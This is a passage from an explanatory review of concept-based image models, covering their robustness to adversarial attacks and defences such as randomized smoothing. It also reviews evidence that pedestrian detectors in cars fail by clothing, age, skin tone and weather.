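The bottleneck was slightly less stable at every level, but after correction for multiple tests, only the difference at five flipped concepts was statistically significant. Even that difference is doubtful, because the five sets of pictures used for the comparison could overlap. A changed answer can also be correct, since a bird with ten of its fifteen concepts reversed may look like a different species.

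On RIVAL-10, the predictions of both classifiers almost never changed when fewer than ten concepts were flipped. With ten flipped, 6.2% of predictions changed for the standard model and 6.1% for the bottleneck.

### Longer concept lists and similar classes

Zhang and colleagues then lengthened the list of concepts for RIVAL-10. With 27 concepts and ten of them flipped, the bottleneck changed its answer for 9.29% of pictures and the standard model for 9.42%. This difference is not meaningful, because the spread between sets of pictures was about 0.9 points. With 36 concepts, the standard model did more clearly better, changing its answer for 2.65% of pictures against the bottleneck's 3.11%.

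The researchers suggest that extra concepts can help when they are redundant and harm when they are correlated. But the standard model's rate also changed, from 5.8% with 18 concepts to 9.4% with 27 and 2.7% with 36. That model has no concept list, so the longer lists must have changed the test pictures themselves. Ten flips also reverse more than half of the concepts in a list of 18 but only slightly more than a quarter in a list of 36.

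Adding similar classes to the task gave a larger effect. With ten extra classes that resembled the original ones, a geometric change of up to 0.5 altered 9.9% of the standard ResNet-50's answers and 7.4% of the bottleneck's. Zhang and colleagues conclude that bottlenecks are especially useful when classes look alike. But the bottleneck did worse in their tests with another network, DenseNet-161, where 12.2% of its answers changed, compared with 9.1% of the standard model's. The choice of network seems to matter at least as much as whether it has a bottleneck.

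### Guarantees from randomized smoothing

Random changes show how a model behaves on average, and an attack shows one way to make it fail. Neither can prove that no successful attack exists. Randomized smoothing can, within a limited distance. It runs the classifier on many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the two most common answers have probabilities p_A and p_B, no change smaller than

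R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the smoothed answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1, probabilities of 90% and 10% give R = 0.128, while 60% and 40% give only 0.025. In practice, p_A and p_B are estimates from a finite sample, so the guarantee holds with a stated confidence, here 95%.

The size of R depends on where the noise is added. Zhang and colleagues added it to the latent code, so their guarantee covers changes to that code but not to individual pixels.

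On bird pictures at σ = 0.1, the smoothed standard model kept the reference answer 81.7% of the time and had an average R of 0.103, compared with 77.2% and 0.092 for the bottleneck. On RIVAL-10 the two models were equal, because nearly all noisy copies of a picture got the same answer and R reached the highest value that can be proven with 1,000 copies.

A similar method flips each concept at random and certifies how many concepts an attacker could flip without changing the model's answer. For birds, the average was below 0.01 for both models, so there was practically no guarantee against even one flip. On RIVAL-10, with a 20% chance of randomly flipping each concept, both models could withstand about three deliberate flips.

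PixPNet, a part-based classifier like PIP-Net, changed its answer more often than the standard model in all four tests with birds. When predictions had to survive one flipped concept, the method could certify at most 1.75% of them for either model.

### Results under a deliberate attack

For the generated birds, Zhang and colleagues also ran a strong version of PGD through the whole system, including the generator. The attack adjusted either the latent code or the concept values. The table gives the percentage of pictures on which the attack did not change the answer.

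| Attack | Standard | Bottleneck | Standard, smoothed | Bottleneck, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent code, limit 0.01 | 29.5 | 37.5 | 33.5 | 47.0 |
| Latent code, limit 0.03 | 8.0 | 23.5 | 16.5 | 33.5 |
| Concepts, limit 0.01 | 72.0 | 60.5 | 80.5 | 71.0 |
| Concepts, limit 0.03 | 44.0 | 41.0 | 58.5 | 55.5 |

The bottleneck withstood attacks on the latent code better and attacks on the concepts worse. Its decision depends on a short list of concept scores. This may filter out many of the changes that a latent-code attack makes, but leave the bottleneck more exposed to changes in the concepts themselves. The figures are multiples of half a point, which implies 200 pictures, so the three-point gap in the last row is only six pictures. The 15.5-point gap under the stronger latent-code attack is 31 pictures, which is harder to attribute to chance.

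That advantage did not appear in the other tests on the same birds, where random changes and smoothing slightly favoured the standard model. A worst-case attack can give a different result from random noise, but the attack may also have worked less well on the bottleneck for technical reasons. The researchers used only one of the four attacks in Croce and Hein's test, and they describe the experiment as a stress test, not a direct contest between the models. Running the other three attacks would help decide between these explanations.

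Several limits make it hard to apply these results to the car. All the pictures came from generators, and the researchers built every bottleneck on an already trained network. They did not attack pixels directly, so the study doesn't replace the tests by Sinha and Rasheed. An attacker on the street has no latent code to adjust, but can change a concept by changing clothes.

### Moving the class boundaries farther away

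Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, tried to protect the step from concepts to class. For a linear head, the smallest change in the concept scores that takes an image from class y to class t has length

‖δ‖ = (score of y − score of t) / ‖w_t − w_y‖

where w_y and w_t are the two classes' weights. This is the same distance to the boundary that shrank when the engineer deleted clothing in the theory section. Sridhar's defence adds a training penalty, −log(1 + ‖δ‖²), that rewards larger distances. The test used 15 bird species and 312 concepts.

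| Strength of penalty | Accuracy (%) | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.2 | 0.46 |
| 0.083 | 70.2 | 14.30 |
| 0.100 | 61.6 | 4,250 |
| 1.000 | 46.0 | 36.8 million |

Sridhar reports a distance above 4,200 with an accuracy loss of 2.2%, but the detailed results show a loss of 10.6 points at that distance. At the recommended setting of 0.083, the loss is two points and the distance is 14.30.

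The distances are hard to believe. Every concept score lies between 0 and 1, so no change to an image can move the 312 scores a distance of more than √312, or about 17.7. If the nearest wrong class were farther away than that for even one correctly labelled picture, the head would give every picture the same label and could not tell 15 species apart. A distance of 14.30 is possible, but it is equivalent to completely reversing about 204 of the 312 scores. The measure therefore seems a poor guide to how hard an attack would be.

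An attack on pixels would test the defence better. Sridhar shows two examples in which the defended model kept its answer and the undefended one did not, but two examples are too few to establish a success rate.

### Tolerating a few wrong concepts

Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, assume that an attacker will change some concepts and try to keep the class correct anyway. Their model groups concepts into attributes, such as colour and shape. One network estimates the probability of each attribute's value. A probabilistic circuit, a network of sums and products that stores a probability distribution, then gives the probability of each class for every combination of attributes a:

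P(y | x) = Σ P(a | x) P(y | a), summed over all combinations a

Suppose a no-entry sign has the attributes red, circle and slash. If an attack makes the network see blue, most of the weight moves to "blue, circle, slash", which matches no known sign and contributes little to "no entry". The robust version counts this combination towards the class it most resembles, provided that it differs in no more than r attributes:

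r = ⌊(d − 1)/2⌋

Here d is the smallest number of attributes by which any two classes differ, and the brackets round down. With d = 3 the model can tolerate one wrong attribute, and with d = 5 it can tolerate two. Error-correcting codes repair damaged messages in the same way.

Suppose the hypothetical car uses the attributes head, arms, legs and coat. A pedestrian in a coat is (1, 1, 1, 1) and a coat on a rail is (0, 0, 0, 1), so they differ in three attributes and d = 3. If an attack hides the pedestrian's head, the result (0, 1, 1, 1) is still closer to the pedestrian. But an ordinary obstruction, such as a parked car hiding the legs, can already cause the one error that d = 3 tolerates. The same attack then gives (0, 1, 0, 1), which is closer to the coat on the rail.

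Chen and Zhao prove an upper limit on how much an attack can change the class probabilities. With K attributes, the limit for the robust version is

e^(Kε) − 1

and the limit for the original version is this number times half the number of possible attribute combinations. With four attributes of three values each, that is 40.5 times as large.

The proof makes two strong assumptions: that the attributes are independent given the image, and that the attribute network is randomised so that an allowed change to the image can alter the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε (differential privacy). Ordinary networks don't meet the second condition. The proof also compares only upper limits, so the model with the smaller limit may still do worse on a given attack. Because a change in probabilities, as measured here, can never exceed 1, the limit is useful only when Kε, the number of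 attributes times ε, is below about 0.69. With five attributes, ε must be below about 0.14.

The experiments were encouraging where the classes were far apart. In one task, the model had to add up five handwritten digits, each treated as an attribute. A PGD attack altered one digit at a time, changing each pixel by up to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. The original version's accuracy fell below 40%, while the robust version's stayed above 80%. On generated faces, the two versions did equally well.

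On a set of traffic signs, the robust version did no better than the original. Diamond-shaped signs in this set were always white, and Chen and Zhao suspect that the network had learned to infer colour from shape. An attack on one attribute did damage the predictions for others, which can cause more than the one error that the model tolerates. Adversarial training of the attribute network reduced this problem and improved both versions.

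The researchers selected these signs so that any two classes differed in at least three attributes. In the original collection, some classes differ in only one attribute, so r = 0 and the method can't correct any errors. The attacks also targeted attributes rather than the final class. An attacker who knew the defence would target the class directly, by looking for a combination of attribute errors that changes the predicted class.

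### Recognising classes without training pictures

Zero-shot models use concepts to recognise classes that were missing from their training images. If a model can detect "horse-like" and "stripes", it can label a zebra without having seen one. In *Adversarial Robustness in Zero-Shot Learning*, Peng, Ye and colleagues (2025) attacked three such models on photographs of animals, birds and scenes.

When the models had to choose only among new classes, one step of an ordinary attack barely reduced their accuracy. ReZSL's accuracy on animals, for example, fell from 68.0% to 67.2%. Five steps reduced the accuracy of all three models to nearly zero on every dataset. Classifying through concepts gave no useful protection here, although the study did not include an ordinary classifier for comparison.

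When familiar and new classes were mixed, the attack's measured success depended on a constant, γ. Zero-shot models favour classes from training, so they subtract γ from the scores of those classes. Peng and colleagues tuned γ on clean images and then attacked, which cut ReZSL's accuracy on familiar animals from 84.8% to zero. The attack had mostly caused the model to mistake familiar classes for new ones, so lowering γ from 3.8 to 0.8 afterwards raised that accuracy to 35.9%, with 31.5% on new animals.

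Peng and colleagues then designed an attack that widens the gap between the scores of familiar and new classes. Even with the best γ, the two accuracies were 3.2% and 5.9%. This is good evidence that the weakness is real, and it shows why a model should be tested at more than one threshold. The partial recovery from the first attack would be hard in practice, because whoever adjusts γ would have to know an attack was under way.

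The researchers also attacked the concepts. In one model, this raised the error in the predicted concepts for new classes by 64% to 87%, depending on the dataset. When the attack had to keep the class unchanged, the damage was smaller and stopped growing after five steps. This limit makes sense because concepts that move too far change the class.

### Using concepts to detect attacks

If attacks disturb concepts, concept scores might reveal an attack. Kim and colleagues suggested this when they found unusual concept scores in their fake zebras. *Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a sparse autoencoder that could be used this way. Some of its features stand for concepts chosen in advance, and each of these learns from one label for whether the concept is in the image and another for where it is. The remaining features can represent anything else.

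The location labels help keep each concept tied to the right part of the picture. In early layers of a ResNet-18, the features for facial concepts reconstructed the face better than the background, where the error was about 1.4 to 1.5 times as large. A rival method that represents concepts as vectors had about equal error in both.

Ding and colleagues use unclear concept scores as a sign that the classifier may be wrong, and test this on images altered by a one-step attack. This is a reasonable first check, but a one-step attack is not designed to evade detection. Sinha and colleagues use a search that steers concept scores while keeping the class fixed, which suggests that a determined attacker could evade it.

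Li and colleagues (2026) found that sparse autoencoder features in language models can also be fragile, even when they are highly interpretable.

### New poses and new backgrounds

All these defences assume that the attacker starts from one image and changes it slightly. In *Concept-Based Adversarial Attack*, Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025) instead attack with entirely new pictures of the same object, which in their main example is one particular corgi. They note that better defences have made small pixel changes less reliable as an attack.

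The method starts with a handful of photographs of the dog and uses an image generator to produce many more, with different poses, viewpoints and surroundings. A second generative model learns from this collection which pictures still show the same dog. The attack then samples from

p(attack image) ∝ p(image shows this dog) × p(image favours the wrong class)

The first factor keeps the dog recognisable, and the second is higher for pictures that fool the classifier. A traditional attack fits the same formula, with closeness to a single photograph as the first factor. Allowing any picture of the dog gives the attacker far more options, and the reported success rates are higher than for attacks that start from one image.

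Such a picture, like a note stuck on an object, exceeds any small limit on pixel changes, so adversarial training with faint changes may not help much. However, the new pose or background may not be what fools the classifier. The classifier guides the sampling, so the picture may also contain faint patterns that fool it. Photographing a real dog in the same pose and place would show how much the visible change matters.

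For the car, a similar attack would search through pictures of one pedestrian in different clothes, postures and streets until the classifier failed. An engineer could run this search before the car goes abroad, then photograph real people in the situations where the classifier failed.

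## Field evidence on clothing, climate and country

The hypothetical car fails abroad because people there dress differently. Researchers have measured parts of this problem in photographs and on test tracks, and their results support some parts of the example more than others.

### Household objects around the world

The best-known evidence on country and custom is a 2019 study in which Terrance DeVries and colleagues tested six image-recognition systems on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household items from rich and poor homes in many countries. The systems were about 15 to 20 percentage points more accurate on items from the United States than on items from Somalia or Burkina Faso. After looking through the errors, the researchers suggested that some objects look different from home to home, such as soap that is a bar in one and a pump bottle in another. Other objects appear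 in unfamiliar places, such as a toothbrush outside a bathroom.

In 2023, Vikram Ramaswamy and colleagues released GeoDE, a set of nearly 62,000 pictures of 40 kinds of object, taken by people they paid in six regions of the world. Megan Richards and colleagues then tested nearly 100 models on GeoDE and Dollar Street to see whether progress on the usual benchmarks carries over to photographs from around the world. As models improved on ImageNet, they improved up to 2.5 times as much on standard robustness tests, such as blurred or noisy copies of ImageNet pictures, as on the global photographs. The gap between regions was also more than three times as large for the best models as for the weakest. Such a gap can grow even when results improve in every region, if they improve more in the regions that were already ahead.

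The newest models in that comparison date from 2023, so it doesn't show how today's much larger models would perform. It also covers household items such as soap and toothbrushes rather than street scenes. Koh and colleagues left a driving dataset out of WILDS because a change of location hardly lowered accuracy, so driving models won't necessarily be less accurate in some countries than in others.

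### Which pedestrians detectors miss

In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 images from European and American cities. They labelled the pedestrians by age and gender, and used existing skin-tone labels for the American images. They included only people at least 50 pixels tall and mostly unobstructed, which excluded the hardest cases. The table gives the percentage of people that some of the detectors missed.

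| Detector | Adults | Children | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.1 | 26.6 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| YOLOX | 12.6 | 42.5 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| CSP | 37.7 | 50.4 | 61.4 | 64.8 |
| PRNet | 44.7 | 61.3 | 59.7 | 59.4 |
| Mean of all eight | 23.8 | 43.9 | 30.2 | 29.7 |

All eight detectors missed children more often than adults, by 20 percentage points on average. An earlier audit, *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019), also found that detectors performed clearly worse on children. Li and colleagues think size is a likely reason, because the people the detectors missed tended to take up less of the image, as children do. One could test this by comparing children and adults who appear equally tall, such as a 1.2-metre child 20 metres away and a 1.8-metre adult 30 metres away. If detectors still missed the child more often, size in the image could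 not fully explain the gap.

The result for skin tone has changed since the study first appeared. IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Cars May Be Biased Against Skin Color, Children* (2023) reported a gap of 7.52% against people with darker skin. In the current version, the average gap is 0.44 points in the opposite direction and is not statistically significant. Three of the eight detectors showed a significant difference, and all three missed people with lighter skin more often. Intertraffic's *Nowhere to hide*, an article about driverless taxis, still repeats the old figure, putting the gap at about 8%.

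The detectors missed men and women equally often by day, but at night they missed 33.2% of men and 36.6% of women. Clothing could explain part of the night-time gap, but so could height or where people were walking, and the labels don't record what anyone wore.

### Dummies in different clothes

On a test track, engineers can change a pedestrian's clothes and keep everything else the same. Siddartha Khastgir, who leads research on safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, told Intertraffic that collaborators in Canada had experimental evidence that pedestrian detection can depend on clothing, possibly including winter clothing. The article doesn't identify the experiments, but one large series of Canadian track tests fits the description.

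In that series, engineers ran more than 1,000 tests of automatic emergency brakes on 13 cars from model years 2019 to 2021. The standard dummy wears blue trousers and a black shirt. When the engineers added a hat and a dark jacket, two of the four cars tested did worse and the other two did at least as well as before. When they also added an umbrella and a bag, all five cars tested avoided the dummy less often. The colour of the clothes had no significant effect. Changes to the dummy's outline mattered more, particularly an umbrella on the adult dummy and a backpack on the child dummy.

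This is a useful hint for the car example, because a long robe hides the gap between the legs and so changes a person's outline far more than a new colour would. But each car was tested in only some of the conditions, usually about five times each, and a collision doesn't always mean the car failed to detect the dummy. For example, when the dummy wore a jacket and carried a bag, one car gave its warning earlier than in the standard test but still hit the dummy in all five runs.

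In the American study *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2024) drove three 2023 car models at 40 km/h towards a dummy crossing the road in the dark. They dressed it in black, in white, in black with a reflective jacket, or in black with reflective strips that highlight limb movement. The Subaru Forester hit the dummy in 2% of the runs, the Honda CR-V in 84% and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%. The Honda and the Mazda did not slow down at all when the dummy wore the reflective strips, although these help human drivers notice a pedestrian.

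The American motoring organisation AAA compared the dummy's standard clothes with the fluorescent and reflective outfit that road workers wear. Its *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) gives results for four cars from model years 2024 and 2025, again at 40 km/h. The table shows how many of five night-time runs ended without a collision.

| Car | Standard clothes | High-visibility clothes |
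|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 2 | 0 |
| Toyota Camry | 5 | 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 1 | 3 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 4 | 5 |
| All four, of 20 runs | 12 | 13 |

Only the Accord did worse with high-visibility clothes, and the evidence for this is weak because it rests on two runs. If clothing made no difference and two of the ten runs ended well, both would be runs with standard clothes 22% of the time. The warnings are slightly stronger evidence, because the Accord warned its driver in three of the five runs with standard clothes and in none of the others, which would happen by chance about 8% of the time.

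These experiments are better evidence about clothing than comparisons of street photographs, because the same dummy crossed the same road in different clothes. They do not show which part of the car causes the problem, though Kidd and Spivey suggest that the hardware may be inadequate or the detection algorithms too brittle. If reflective cloth dazzles the camera, for example, the image loses information that no concept edit could restore.

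Khastgir says that clothing may have been a problem for the rudimentary systems of the mid-2000s but that the industry now has it under control. The results for cars as new as 2025 make that hard to accept for ordinary driver assistance. They are weaker evidence about driverless taxis, which often carry more sensors, and none of the tests used a robe.

### Lidar, radar and movement

Studies of photographs test a detector on one image at a time, while a vehicle usually has other sources of information. Lidar measures an object's distance and shape by timing the return of laser pulses, so it doesn't rely on daylight. Most automotive lidars use near-infrared light, which common clothing fabrics reflect well, so lidar may clearly detect a coat that appears black in a camera image. Radar measures how fast an object is approaching or receding. Combined with a few seconds of video, it could help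 distinguish a walking person from a coat on a rail.

How much this helps depends on whether the sensors fail on the same people. Suppose the camera misses 20% of pedestrians in robes and the lidar misses 5%. If the failures are independent and either sensor can trigger the brakes, the car misses

0.20 × 0.05 = 1%

of them. If the lidar fails only on people whom the camera also misses, the car misses 5%. And if the software waits until both sensors agree, which would reduce false alarms, independent failures leave it missing

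1 − 0.80 × 0.95 = 24%

of them, more than the camera alone. An image-only study can estimate the 20%, but it can't show which of these cases applies to a given vehicle.

Bad weather could make cameras and lidar fail at the same time. Fog, rain and snow hide people from cameras and also weaken lidar. In simulations, lidar had more trouble with black objects than with white ones, particularly in bad weather.

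### Snow, fog and sandstorms

Ordinary street photographs contain little bad weather. Li and colleagues found only 277 rainy images in their collection, against 3,800 dry ones, and too few with fog or snow to analyse. Some research groups therefore record bad weather themselves. One Canadian team drove a car with eight cameras and a lidar around the Waterloo region in winter and labelled the objects in 7,000 frames, so researchers can test both kinds of sensor on the same snowy scenes.

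The Canadian track tests also covered snow. The engineers kept the road surface suitable for braking and changed only the dummy's background, much as Waterbirds does with birds. With snow in the background, four of five cars hit the adult dummy more often than against bare asphalt. With the child dummy, three of four cars did worse and one did better. White surroundings can evidently affect how a real car performs, but the tests don't show whether the software had learned to associate people with asphalt or the dummy's outline was harder to pick out.

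Image generators offer more control over the amount of snow. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, trained a small set of weight changes Δ for each class and each kind of weather, and added it to the generator's weights θ at an adjustable strength s:

θ′ = θ + sΔ

Raising s adds more snow to a picture while mostly preserving the object and the layout. For a classifier f and a picture x(s) of class y, the failure point is the smallest strength at which the answer is wrong:

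s_fail = min{s : f(x(s)) ≠ y}

The benchmark has about 192,000 pictures of 100 ImageNet classes. It covers snow, rain, fog, smog, dust, sandstorms and eight artistic styles. The researchers tested more than 40 classifiers and found that their ranking could change with the strength of a shift, so a single average can hide the level at which a model becomes unreliable. Failures built up gradually as snow increased, but many models failed abruptly at about the same strength of cartoon style.

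To test how realistic their generated weather was, Dünkel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on OOD-CV, a set of real photographs labeled by weather. The model's accuracy on the generated pictures stayed near 95% up to a strength of 1.5 and began to fall at 2.0. Fog reduced it most. The model did worse on the real bad-weather photographs. The researchers think those photographs also differ in quality and size, which would make the weather look more harmful than it is.

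The generated pictures have a similar problem. A generator learns from photographs in which snow appears with other things, and it may add those things too. Dünkel and colleagues therefore warn that the intended change is not always the cause of a failure. If an engineer asked for a street in a sandstorm, the generator might also change how the people are dressed. Testing the car on such pictures would then mix up the effects of climate and clothing.

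### The case for more data and larger models

Perhaps none of these gaps requires concept control to close. Models have become more robust as they have grown and as training has improved, without anyone specifying which concepts they should ignore. CNS-Bench gives some of the clearest figures. Its relative error is the sum of the extra mistakes a model makes as a shift gets stronger, divided by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012. A score of 0.5 means that the shifts harm the model half as much as they harm AlexNet. DeiT3 is a family of vision transformers in several sizes, and the scores are averages over all 14 weather and style shifts.

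| Model | Relative error |
|---|---|
| DeiT3, small | 0.75 |
| DeiT3, medium | 0.76 |
| DeiT3, base | 0.61 |
| DeiT3, large | 0.57 |
| DeiT3, huge | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16, trained with labels on ImageNet | 0.93 |
| ViT-B/16, trained first on the larger ImageNet-21k | 0.72 |
| ViT-B/16, trained first on ImageNet without labels (DINO) | 0.64 |

Larger models did better up to a point, though Dünkel and colleagues note that part of this benefit comes from higher accuracy on unaltered pictures. More data also helped, but the best result for ViT-B/16 came from a different training method on the original photographs.

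Cars have improved as well. In 2019, AAA ran its night-time test 16 times with earlier versions of the same four models, and every run ended in a collision. In 2025, the cars avoided a collision in 12 of 20 runs. AAA credits better sensors and software, though the test can't show how much each contributed.

In early experiments, Richards and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a model on more representative photographs and cut the geographic gap by more than two thirds. According to Khastgir, a new United Nations regulation requires developers to show that their training data represent the area where a vehicle will operate. The makers of the hypothetical car would have to show that their training data included enough people in robes before it could drive in the hot country.

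This is a strong argument, but detectors can improve overall without narrowing the gap between groups. In the study by Li and colleagues, the four detectors built for many kinds of object missed an average of 9% of adults and 35% of children, while the four built only for pedestrians missed 38% and 53%. The general detectors missed far fewer people in both groups, but their gap between adults and children was 26 points instead of 15. (The study did not count false alarms, so some detectors may have found more people partly by reporting more boxes.) Richards and colleagues saw the same pattern between regions. A larger model may therefore miss fewer people in robes than a smaller one, but still miss them several times as often as people in coats.

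On this evidence, collecting photographs of people in robes is the better-tested way to help the car detect them, but it would not stop the car from mistaking coats on rails for people.

### Training a detector on body parts

A detector can also be trained to recognize body parts, which people have in every country. Feifel, Bonarens and Köster (2023) did this in *Domain Adaptive Pedestrian Detection Based on Semantic Concepts* to help a detector move from computer-generated street scenes to real ones. Synthetic images are cheap and come with exact labels for every pixel, but detectors trained only on them do badly on real streets.

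Their detector learns one concept vector each for head, torso, arm and leg. Let z be the representation at a place in the image that belongs to part k, and c_k the vector for that part. Training pulls the two together by minimising

(1/M) Σ ‖c_k − z‖⁴

over the M places that show a body part. A second penalty pushes the representations of other parts and of the background away from c_k. The detector then accepts a "person" box only if it contains at least one pixel that it has recognised as a body part.

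The table gives the miss rate, in per cent, on real street images, averaged over a range of permitted false-alarm rates. The extra module is a standard network block that combines coarse and fine detail.

| Detector | Trained on real images | Trained on synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 9.6 | 39.6 |
| Body parts as an additional output | 9.0 | 36.4 |
| Body-part concept vectors | 14.2 | 41.0 |
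| Concept vectors with the extra module | 13.3 | 34.0 |

Concept vectors helped with the move from synthetic to real images, but only when combined with the extra module. Without it, the detector with concept vectors did slightly worse than the plain detector. When training used real images, concept vectors made detection worse with or without the module. The version without the module also failed to learn heads, with zero overlap with the true head regions, so the penalty seems to have interfered with learning.

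Two additions brought larger gains. Feifel and colleagues covered bodies and backgrounds with 50 random textures so that the detector would rely more on shape. Combined with some other training changes, this lowered the miss rate from 34.0% to 28.7%. Training on random textures comes close to what the car needs, because a detector trained on arms with many different patterns is less likely to depend on seeing a coat sleeve. The researchers then trained the detector further on unlabeled real images, using its own predictions as labels, which lowered the miss rate to 23.0%.

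As with CONDA's guessed labels, that last step could make the detector keep missing people in unfamiliar clothes. The method labels an area as a pedestrian if the detector's confidence is above 0.6, ignores it if the confidence is between 0.1 and 0.6, and labels anything lower as background. If the original detector gives a person in a robe a score of 0.05, the extra training teaches it to treat people in robes as background.

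The best result on synthetic data, 23.0%, is far worse than the 9.6% that the plain detector reached with real labelled images, which is further evidence for collecting the right photographs. The study didn't vary clothing or country, so it offers only indirect support for using body parts to deal with robes.

In 2023, Mert Keser and colleagues proposed a concept bottleneck that checks "person" detections for parts such as arms and legs. It might reject a coat on a rail that had been mistaken for a person, but it could not recover a pedestrian in a robe whom the detector had missed, because there would be no detection to check. It might also reject a correct detection of someone whose robe covers their arms and legs.

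### Concepts on a real car

Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) also put a concept model into a moving vehicle, as described in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*. *Nature* published a later version of the work in 2026. Their model, CW-Net (concept-wrapper network), explains the car's planner to the person behind the wheel but does not edit the planner to make it drive differently.

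The planner had learned from 80 hours of expert driving to score each possible path by how closely it resembles human driving. Kenny and colleagues replaced its last layer with two new ones. The first predicts concepts that describe the situation, such as "close to cyclist" or "approaching stopped vehicle", and the second computes the score from those predictions. They trained the new layers to choose the same paths as the original planner and left the rest of the network unchanged. In simulation, driving performance changed by less than 1%.

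On new data, CW-Net detected 77% of the situations it should have, but only 23% of its detections were correct. Its concepts were still useful in tests on a closed course. The car kept braking beside a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the reason. CW-Net instead indicated a stopped vehicle, although there was none. When the team removed the cone, the car braked in the same place again.

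In another test, the car stopped safely for a cyclist while the "close to cyclist" concept stayed below 1%. The driver was right to become more careful, because the planner had no suitable input for cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist. A separate set of fixed safety rules had stopped the car.

Kenny and colleagues then described the incidents to 120 people online and asked how much they agreed with the driver's mistaken first explanation. Those who had seen CW-Net's output rated their agreement at 3.37 on average, compared with 5.46 for those who had seen a generic message.

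This is good evidence that concepts can help a person understand a self-driving car, but it is of limited use for clothing. The planner receives a list of objects already found by the perception software, not camera images, so a pedestrian in a robe whom the software misses won't be on the list. Removing the cone showed only that the cone didn't cause the braking. To show that the "stopped vehicle" concept did, the team would have had to set it to zero and see whether the car drove on.

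### An experiment that would test the clothing explanation

Comparisons between countries or groups of people can show that a gap exists, but not that a clothing concept inside the model causes it, because streets in two countries also differ in light, walls, traffic and the distance at which people cross. Track tests remove most of these differences, but they measure only how the car behaves, not what happens inside its model. To test the explanation, researchers need to change the clothing and then change something inside the model.

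An engineer could film the same people walking the same route in the hot country, once in a coat and once in a robe, and randomise which they wear first. If D is the share of images in which the model finds the person, the effect of clothing is

G = D(coat) − D(robe)

Suppose the model finds 95% of the people in coats and 70% of the same people in robes, so that G is 25 points. These numbers are invented. The engineer then takes each image of a person in a robe, with representation h, and the matching image of that person in a coat, with representation h_coat. With v as the clothing direction, scaled to length 1, the edit is

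h′ = h + (v·h_coat − v·h)v

This gives the image with the robe the clothing value of the image with the coat and leaves the rest of the representation unchanged. If the model now finds 90% of the people in robes, the edit has closed 20 points of the 25-point gap, which suggests that this direction accounts for most of it. The engineer should repeat the edit along random directions, with changes of the same size. If those edits also raised the rate to 90%, the first result would be little evidence about clothing. The opposite edit, which gives people in coats the clothing value of a robe, should make the model miss more of them.

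The edit might also barely narrow the gap. A pale robe against a white wall may leave too little contrast for the earlier layers to detect an outline, or the robe may hide the legs that the model relies on. In either case, better cameras or more training images would be more promising than any change to the clothing concept.

Even a successful edit would need to be compared with retraining. The engineer will have filmed dozens of people in robes for the experiment, and could use half of those images to retrain an unedited copy of the model, then test both versions on people who weren't used to edit or train either one.
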